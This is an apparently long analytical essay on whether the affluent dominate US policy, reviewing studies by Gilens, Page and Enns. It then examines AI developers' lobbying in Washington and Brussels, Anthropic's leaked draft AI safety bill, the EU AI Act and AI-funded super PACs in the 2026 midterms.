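Branham and colleagues describe the inequalities as limited, but their table can also be read as showing larger ones. Proposals that only the affluent supported passed almost as often as those that all three groups supported, while proposals that only the poor and the middle supported passed no more often than those that none of them supported. However, the 24 proposals that only the middle supported passed nearly as often as those that only the affluent supported, and it is easy to find a pattern in rows this small.

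Winters's theory is about wealth, so economic issues are the best place to look for evidence of it. The affluent and the middle disagreed only 35 times over the budget, taxes, labor and the economy, and the affluent won 20 of those disagreements. They did slightly better than on social issues, but chance could easily explain the difference. The affluent did not always push policy to the right. For example, they got the abortion pill RU-486 approved over the opposition of the middle. However, the middle never got a conservative policy adopted that the affluent opposed.

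Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, had already argued that average citizens lose little even where the groups differ. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015), he imagines that 72 percent of the middle and 60 percent of the affluent want more school funding, while 52 percent of the middle and 40 percent of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. Both groups rank school funding first, so a politician who followed either would give it priority. He thought this might explain why the middle doesn't revolt. But in his example most of the middle wants a higher minimum wage and most of the affluent don't, so one group has to lose on that issue even though both rank the two issues the same way.

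Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that he had always distinguished a group's influence from the match between its wishes and policy. He also found that affluent people were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this finding came from 5.1 percent of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate on those proposals would have changed about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004. That is a small share of all policy, but Winters and Page claimed dominance on only a few issues, and 20 outcomes could include several very expensive tax laws.

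### Whether the data can separate the two groups

The middle and the affluent agree so often that a regression can separate their influence only by using the few proposals on which they differ. The raw correlation between their preferences is 0.94. Gilens and Page attributed part of that to errors shared by the two estimates, which come from the same surveys, and corrected it to 0.78.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, checked whether even 0.78 is too high. He generated artificial data with the same correlations and a known level of influence for each group, then ran a regression like the original one. When he set the true coefficient for average citizens to 0.4, about half that for the affluent, the estimate for average citizens was still essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials.

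Bashir calculated that a true value of about 0.4 was some 40 percent as likely to produce the published result as a true value of 0.03. The evidence therefore favors Gilens and Page at odds of about two and a half to one, which is too weak to support their claim that their results could "decisively" reject the idea that the majority rules. Bashir also found that swapping the two groups' coefficients hardly changed how many policy changes the model predicted correctly.

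The most recent criticism, by Enns (2026), is mainly about an analysis in Gilens's earlier work. To get around the high correlation, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. This seems sensible, but it can erase influence that exists. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog illustrated the problem with four proposals, in a comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (Gelman, 2026):

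| Proposal | Poor in favor | Rich in favor | Chance of adoption if both count equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four proposals, more support from either group goes with a higher chance of adoption. In proposals 2 and 3 alone, where the groups differ, the chance is 50 percent both times, so neither group seems to have any influence.

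In Gilens's real data, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support, and there were more of them. Combining them with the other proposals inflates the estimated response to the affluent and hides the response to the poor. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within two sets of cases disappears or reverses in the combined data.

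Enns simulated a government that gave the poor and the affluent equal weight, then applied Gilens's method. The method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had found in the real data. After a correction for the paradox, the real coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. Two recent studies that used the same kind of restriction, Kopkin and Roberts (2023) and Mathisen (2024), had found that policy ignores women's preferences or even moves against them. Those findings disappeared after the same correction.

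The corrected figures don't prove that the groups have equal influence either. When Enns simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, the corrected method still showed a response to the poor. He concludes that these data can't show which income group policy follows. The 2014 regression avoids this problem because it used all the proposals, but Enns finds that its result depends heavily on the size of the shared survey error, which nobody knows.

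Enns then treats the public as a single group and finds that policy follows its preferences at least as closely as those of business groups. This is evidence against the view that lobbies decide everything. But it can't show which part of the public has influence, because the public's overall views correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent.

Gelman wondered how much this changes politically, and whether people had already understood Gilens to mean roughly that proposals do better when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replied that this pattern may not be an advantage for the affluent at all. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. Giving that cut a better chance of passing would have gone against the wishes of more than four in five affluent people. This reply is convincing about the affluent, but it doesn't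 rule out influence by oligarchs. Enns himself suggests that billionaires or the largest corporations may sometimes want things that nearly everyone else opposes, and he thinks the superrich probably do have undue influence, though Gilens's data can't show it.

Results from other data are mixed. Enns cites a 2013 study by Brunner, Ross and Washington, who compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighborhoods had voted on the same issues. They did not find that poorer residents were less well represented. Other researchers he cites find that the gap in representation depends on the state, the policy and the party in power.

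### Billionaires who act but rarely speak

Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright studied the policy preferences of the very rich in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), a pilot survey of 83 people in the Chicago area with a median wealth of about $7.5 million. Forty percent of them wanted a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78 percent of the public. Only 35 percent thought the federal government should spend whatever it takes to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87 percent of the public. The wealthy respondents were also more conservative than the public on taxes and economic regulation.

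With 83 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so gaps of 38 and 52 points are too large to be sampling noise. But the respondents came from a single metropolitan area and may differ from the people who refused to take part. Most also had far less than $1 billion. Those worth $40 million or more seemed even more conservative, but very few were in the sample.

Billionaires rarely answer surveys, so Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe searched for everything that the 100 richest Americans had said or done about certain policies over ten years. In *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018) they report that 97 percent had said nothing in public about Social Security policy. Many had nonetheless given large sums to politicians who wanted to cut the program, which most Americans oppose. Outspoken billionaires such as Warren Buffett are not typical.

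They called this combination of political action and public silence "stealth politics." It makes billionaires hard to hold accountable, since voters can't argue with a position that nobody has stated. It also makes their aims hard to study, because a person who gives $500,000 to a Republican committee may care about Social Security, taxes, abortion or a friend's career. A donation to a single-purpose group is much better evidence of what the donor wants. Silence alone can't count as evidence of influence, because then finding no trace of oligarchs would confirm that they were at work.

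### What money buys

Money helps people get meetings with congressional officials. For the field experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2015), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal political organization that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had donated to campaigns. The organization told randomly chosen offices that the supporters were donors and told the rest only that they lived in the district. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

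Random assignment makes the experiment some of the best evidence on money in politics, because it rules out other explanations for the difference. But the experiment only measured access to meetings and did not track what the legislators did next. The participants were also ordinary local donors. A billionaire would probably get a better meeting, but might not change more minds.

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that companies would spend far more on politics if money reliably bought policy. In 2000 the government spent $134 billion on defense procurement, while defense companies and their employees gave only a little over $10 million to candidates and parties. After accounting for party and ideology, the researchers also found that donations had little detectable effect on how legislators voted. They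 concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to other causes they like.

This is a good argument against the idea that politicians sell votes, but a weaker one against the power of wealth in general. Winters doesn't consider donations the main tool of oligarchs, and lobbying budgets are larger. Wealth could also bring influence without being spent, since a legislator who expects a rich opponent to fund a rival may give way beforehand. The article also came out before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to unlimited election spending by companies and by groups that pool their donors' money.

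Spending more on lobbying doesn't seem to reliably secure the desired policy either. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). According to Gilens and Page's summary, outcomes tended to favor the side with more resources, but only modestly. One reason is that the sides are usually mixed, with rich companies and poor charities in the same coalition. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

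Baumgartner's team suggested that money may still matter, because existing policy already includes the advantages the wealthy won in earlier fights. The wealthy may need only to keep policy as it is, and a study of attempts to change it would find them winning without unusual effort. This explanation fits old subjects such as the tax code better than new ones, where there is no existing policy for earlier lobbying to have shaped.

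But blocking laws doesn't always preserve the status quo, so who gains from inaction depends on what happens without new legislation. At a UVA Law (2022) discussion of the 2014 article, the tax scholar Daniel Shaviro pointed out that deadlock favors changes that happen automatically. If Congress had never linked tax brackets to inflation, rising prices would push people into higher brackets, and legislators would have to act to prevent a tax increase.

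### What to expect on a single issue

These studies describe averages, and knowing what rich people want on a particular issue is a poor guide to the outcome. The full regression by Gilens and Page explains 7.4 percent of the variation in whether proposals passed. Even when both the affluent and the interest groups strongly favored a change, it happened only 56 percent of the time.

The defeat of a proposal that rich people opposed is especially weak evidence of their power, because most proposals fail anyway. Take the 2014 estimates at face value. A proposal fails about 70 percent of the time when the affluent are evenly split, and 82 percent of the time when four in five of them oppose it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such opposition has this effect or none. After seeing one proposal fail, the probability that it has the effect should be

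0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.70) ≈ 54 percent,

up from 50. A long series of defeats would be more informative, provided that the cases were independent and that nobody had picked them because the rich won.

Passing a law is harder than blocking one, so rich people show more influence when they get a new law that most others oppose, particularly if it repeals an existing rule. Stronger evidence also comes from cases where legislators change a broadly supported proposal in the specific ways a wealthy opponent requested. To study either kind of case, researchers need to know who met whom, what they requested and which words in the bill changed. Comparing polls with outcomes doesn't provide this information.

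The research gives some reason to expect wealth to affect some issues more than others. Gilens studied proposals prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, and money may well have more influence on issues that few voters follow. Disputes among rich people should be harder to predict, because the 2014 regression includes how many affluent people favored each proposal but not how much each side spent.

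## Lobbying by AI developers in Washington and Brussels

American companies have to disclose little of what researchers would need to trace a rule change to lobbying. AI developers' federal filings show how much they spend on lobbying and roughly which subjects they raise, but not what they want. Journalists and campaigners have found out more about two cases: a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted and Politico published in October 2026, and the European Union's AI Act, which developers have lobbied over for years in a political system with little campaign money.

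### What lobbyists do for their clients

Companies hire lobbyists partly for the people they know. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent. They still knew as much about policy, so their clients had evidently been paying for their connection to the senator.

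The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying can be useful without changing anyone's mind, because it works like a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. A member of the House may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, who cover everything from farm policy to war, so a lobbyist who supplies research and counts votes can help a sympathetic member get much more done on AI. But the subsidy achieves little if nobody in a position to act shares the client's goal, which may be one reason lobbying spending predicts outcomes so poorly.

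Developers also have technical information that officials can't easily get elsewhere. They know how long a safety evaluation takes, what it costs and which of their planned models will cross a computing threshold. They can use this knowledge to help officials correct a badly designed rule. They can also describe the test that would delay a release by months and leave out the one that takes a week, and a congressional aide would have trouble noticing the omission.

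Lobbyists often bring legislators finished text as well, since bills must be written in legal language. A single clause can be worth far more to a company than its lobbying budget. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Meta tried to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims over child safety and privacy, ending thousands of lawsuits.

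Trade associations let competitors share the cost of lobbying and take unpopular positions without putting their own names on them. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying and NetChoice spent $60,000. Both are associations of technology companies.

People also move between companies and government. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI policy. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Governments need people who understand AI, and most of these people have worked for developers or could. As officials, they may come to see the industry's problems as the important ones, or be lenient with a possible future employer.

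The industry's most senior figures don't need a lobbyist to get a meeting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One treats such access as bought with lobbying and donations. That may be part of the explanation, but a president who wanted the industry to grow would probably have invited the heads of its biggest companies anyway.

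### What disclosure reports leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to report every quarter what they spent on federal lobbying, which lobbyists they used, which subjects and bills they raised, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. They don't have to report which officials they met, what position they took, how much they spent on each subject or what text they proposed.

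Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter filing listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its subjects, and contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. The filing could be the same whether a company wanted strict safety standards or none.

A chief executive's meetings often don't appear in lobbying filings, because the act counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, which chief executives rarely do. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia raised its annual lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million while Huang met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed a ban on selling advanced chips to China in July 2025 and lifted it in December. The ban had cost Nvidia an estimated $50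 billion in sales, about 10,000 times the lobbying budget. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but Huang may have persuaded Trump in person, or Trump may have wanted a trade deal with China for his own reasons, and the filings don't show which explanation is right.

The federal reports also exclude most of what companies spend on state legislatures, advertising and think tanks. Testimony to Congress and public comments on proposed regulations don't count as lobbying contacts, though both are public.

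### What the companies spend

Meta spends several times as much on federal lobbying as the companies that mainly develop AI. The table shows spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Issue One, whose first-quarter numbers Tech Oversight reprinted.

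| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, roughly two for every three members of Congress. Thirty-one of the lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

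Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That is hardly more than a year earlier. The growth is among companies that depend more heavily on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year before, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026.

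An increase of 23 percent to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's numbers for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must be counting different things, perhaps because outside lobbying firms file their own reports. Growth rates are therefore meaningful only when calculated from one group's figures.

These lobbying sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is about $7.6 million an hour, as much as all three companies spent on lobbying in three months. Anthropic also spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Meta's quarterly revenue passed $50 billion in 2025, so its lobbying costs about 0.01 percent of its revenue.

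Ansolabehere and colleagues' argument about donations applies to lobbying too. The AI developers could afford to spend a hundred times as much on lobbying but apparently expect little benefit from spending another million dollars, probably because officials have limited time and already know what the companies think. Lobbying budgets are therefore a poor measure of influence. Being able to afford a few dozen good lobbyists matters a lot, but many other groups can afford them too. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. ASCAP, an association of composers and music publishers, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

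Totals for "the AI industry" also combine the budgets of companies that oppose each other. The Project On Government Oversight notes that some companies favor more oversight, although the same article quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on selling chips to China and Nvidia has fought them, so the combined $7.5 million includes money from both sides of that issue.

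### Research on how developers influence policy

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In 2024, before any American state had a frontier AI law, Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on AI policy as *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials consider a problem. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine control over information.

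The interviews show how informed people thought AI developers exerted influence in 2024, but the counts don't measure how strong that influence was. An expert can mention agenda-setting without knowing of any bill it changed. The ranking is still useful because the experts thought agenda-setting was the most common route, and it hardly appears in lobbying disclosures.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety work itself to avoid oversight. A developer that publishes its own evaluations and alignment methods can tell officials that the problem is under control, and the government may then adopt the developer's tests as the standard for judging it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarize the argument in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), writing that such technical claims can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that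 favor AI firms.

Yew and Judge's argument identifies a real risk, but nearly any safety work would fit it. A company may test its models to avoid a law or to find out whether the models are dangerous. Its later requests to legislators are better evidence of its motive than the testing itself. Offering voluntary tests in place of a law fits the argument better than asking legislators to make the tests compulsory.

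Some critics worry instead that large developers want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that the industry doesn't need to capture these rules because big companies originated them. Computing thresholds fit poorly with this view because they exempt most start-ups. The rules could still burden a medium-sized challenger that has just crossed the threshold and has far less revenue than the largest developers to pay for compliance.

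Tran and colleagues tested a theory known as information capture, in which companies win by overwhelming officials with more technical material than anyone else can match. Before issuing a regulation, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, discarded very short comments and mass mailings, and analyzed the remaining 2,664.

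Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but cited less evidence than every other kind of organization. At equal length, comments from governments, civil society groups, universities and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

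Industry also wasn't unusual in citing its own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with cited research. It is weaker evidence about influence, because a developer can describe unpublished test results without citing anything, or explain them in a private meeting. Citations are also weak evidence of whether the agency changed its mind. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

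### The federal bill that Anthropic drafted

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly called on Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported. The company then gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft of such a law, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. Outsiders rarely see what developers propose in private, so the draft is unusually good evidence of what one developer wanted.

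Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

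The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need to convince a federal court.

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, and collected other critics' objections. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied at length. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered him point by point.

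| Provision | Critics' objection | Anthropic's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators register but need no license | They would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| A court decides whether to block a model, without deferring to the department or the evaluators | A dangerous model could remain available during the case | Courts should guard against abuse, but the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power |
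| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider it |
| Federal law overrides state frontier AI laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks | Blocking a model could become harder than it is now | The wording will change to match Anthropic's published framework |

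The reply about the threshold is accurate but incomplete. In California's SB 53, the figures define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on. In Anthropic's draft, they define when the government may block a model. If a model were expected to cause 40 deaths, SB 53's threshold would exempt its developer from some planning and reporting, while the draft's would prevent the government from blocking the model, which is its main power under the bill. The same threshold therefore favors developers much more in the draft than in SB 53.

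The rule on payment leaves a similar gap, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still worry about being hired next year. The draft included neither licensing nor public standards, which would limit how far evaluators could go to please their clients. It also gave the Commerce Department no authority to set standards later, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever changes in the technology made this one outdated.

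Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft told a court deciding whether to block a model to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Cimino compared the procedure to existing law on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz objected that even under that law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterward.

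Anthropic had a recent reason to distrust that arrangement, since the government had ordered two of its models offline in June. Mowshowitz himself thinks the government handled this terribly. Any company might want a judge to check such a power, and so might people with no stake in AI who worry about a president punishing companies he dislikes. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

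The draft still fits the pattern wealth defense predicts. It includes inexpensive duties such as testing and reporting but restricts the power to keep a product off the market. Liability is an exception since, according to Cimino, the draft preserves state common law, under which injured people can sue. Fear of arbitrary government explains the court procedure about as well as wealth defense does, but it doesn't explain why evaluators would need no license.

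Nobody has shown that the draft changed a law. Its publication led Anthropic to promise revisions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported four days later in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. When Amodei again asked Congress for regulation in December, his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

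The newsletter Punchbowl, as relayed by Newsquawk, reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. If this is right, a single developer was able to delay a bipartisan bill before anyone introduced it, which may be a sign of real influence. But the report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish whether Anthropic considered the bill too strong or too weak.

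The leak also makes comparison between developers unfair, because critics can examine Anthropic's proposals clause by clause, while any drafts that OpenAI, Google or Meta gave to congressional offices remain private. The leak therefore does not show that Anthropic asked for more than the other companies did.

### Brussels and the 2023 fight over general-purpose models

Explanations of business influence in the United States often begin with campaign donations, but these matter much less in the European Union. A European political party may accept at most €18,000 a year from any one donor, many member states restrict corporate donations, and the European Commission officials who draft EU laws don't run for election. If developers have influence in Brussels, they must get most of it in other ways.

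AI developers spend money on lobbying in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying. Meta alone spent €10 million. The figures cover every digital subject, from privacy to app stores, and come from a register in which companies estimate their own spending. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Eighty-four were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society groups and one with academics.

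The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and hardly addressed general-purpose models. As legislators began to consider covering these too, American developers argued that the duties should fall mainly on whoever used a model for something risky. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine obtained and published in June 2023. The version of the law that the Parliament adopted that month matched OpenAI's position in not classifying general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but it added separate duties for their developers.

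European developers led the next attempt to weaken those duties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany argued that binding rules on the models themselves would crush European start-ups before they could compete with American ones. Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to Mistral who had been France's digital minister until 2022, advocated for the company. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed to replace binding rules with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties.

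The companies and the governments wanted nearly the same thing, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom. France had wanted a national AI champion for years and would have had reason to protect Mistral even if Mistral had never hired a lobbyist. This is closer to structural power than to anything Winters and Page describe, because the governments feared losing an industry they hoped would make their countries richer and less dependent on the United States. Businesses were also divided. An association of small European technology companies wanted obligations for the big model developers, because otherwise its own members would have to answer for models they hadn't built and couldn't inspect.

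The three governments lost on the main point, because the compromise of December 2023 put binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold got additional duties to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission said at the time that these additional duties covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

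The opponents did win some concessions. Most duties were lighter than those in the Parliament's version, developers could skip much of the documentation for models below the threshold if they released them openly, and a later code would settle the details. Open release was Mistral's strategy, but academics and open-source programmers had asked for the exemption too.

Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Several members of the Parliament complained that Mistral had spent months talking to them about European independence while negotiating with an American company. The investment was small, and Mistral may have meant what it said, but legislators have trouble judging such arguments when they can't see a company's business plans.

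Three of the EU's largest governments and its most promising AI company lost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth has a near-veto. Developers look more influential if the outcome is compared with the Parliament's text, since they got a good deal of it softened. Any judgment of influence from a compromise depends on the starting point. Codes of conduct without penalties are the better starting point here because the companies' allies had asked for them.

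### The 2025 code of practice

The AI Act left open what it means to assess and reduce a serious risk, and a code of practice was supposed to specify this. Developers don't have to sign the code, but following it is the easiest way to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission over about ten months, with comments from around 1,000 participants, and finished it in July 2025.

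Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April that developers had privileged access to the process. Developers had their own workshops with the experts writing the code, while most other participants had to submit written comments or vote for questions on an online platform. The Commission had a reasonable argument for the workshops, since developers would have to carry out the measures. The workshops also gave developers more chances to explain why a measure was impractical, with fewer people present who could disagree.

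Google and Meta objected publicly to early drafts, particularly to compulsory outside testing and to copyright duties that they thought went beyond the law. They got part of what they wanted. The final code requires developers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Earlier drafts treated discrimination and some other risks more strictly than the final code, which only requires developers to consider them.

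Copyright owners were also unhappy with the code, and many said it failed to protect their work. They have large lobbying budgets, so the dispute was not only between wealthy interests and the public.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Refusing gave Meta some freedom in how to comply with the act but did not exempt it. The split suggests that most developers found the final text tolerable, although a company might also sign a code it dislikes to stay on good terms with the regulator.

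### Requests for delay, and enforcement since August 2026

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies wrote to the Commission asking it to pause the AI Act for two years. Mistral signed the letter, but so did the aircraft maker Airbus and ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Most signatories buy or use AI more than they develop it. The Commission refused the next day, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August.

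The European Commission became more accommodating in November, when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Developers, their trade associations and several governments had wanted more time. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's weak economic growth had become a guide for EU policy, had called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU over its technology laws, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Because so many others wanted a delay and the late standards gave a practical reason for one, it is impossible to tell how much the developers' lobbying contributed.

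The proposal postponed the rules on how AI is used, which affect banks, hospitals and employers as well as AI companies. It did not postpone the duties on the most capable models or the date when the Commission could begin enforcing them. One would expect the opposite if a few frontier developers had directed the process for their own benefit.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also impose the act's fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act had already given developers a year between when their duties began and when enforcement began, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

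Enforcement also changes lobbying, because a developer now has to persuade the staff of the Commission's AI Office that a particular risk assessment is good enough, rather than persuade hundreds of legislators and 27 governments. Much of the evidence will be confidential, and the developer will understand it better than anyone else involved. Small companies and civil society groups could read and publicly debate drafts of the AI Act, but they won't be able to do so with most of these decisions.

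## Campaign money from AI developers and investors in 2026

Campaign spending is easier to trace than lobbying because super PACs have to report their donors and which candidates they spent money on. In the 2026 midterms, AI developers and investors funded large campaigns through their own committees. Two networks with opposing demands did most of the spending, using a strategy the cryptocurrency industry had tried two years earlier.

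### How unlimited money reaches a campaign

Federal law lets one person give a congressional candidate $3,500 per election and bars companies from giving candidates anything. But since *Citizens United*, companies can spend any amount on election advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate. A lower court soon extended the ruling's reasoning to pooled donations, which led to the super PAC. A super PAC can take any amount from people, companies or unions and spend it on ads for or against candidates.

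A "social welfare" nonprofit can also take any amount and doesn't have to name its donors, so critics call those that spend on politics "dark money" groups. Campaigning for or against candidates can't be the nonprofit's main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The limit is loose because, as the news site NOTUS explains, ads that praise or attack a politician by name may not count toward it if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". The nonprofit can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor.

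### A strategy from the crypto industry

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI networks' strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC that crypto companies funded for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised an enormous sum, spent much of it against a few candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. If the strategy works, the industry spends heavily to defeat one or two candidates, and hundreds of other politicians decide that regulating it isn't worth a fight.

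Fairshake's main target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". But Ohio voted for Donald Trump by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. In 2026 the industry spent another $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress came from fear of their dominance, and that they have now lost much of that leverage.

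### Leading the Future

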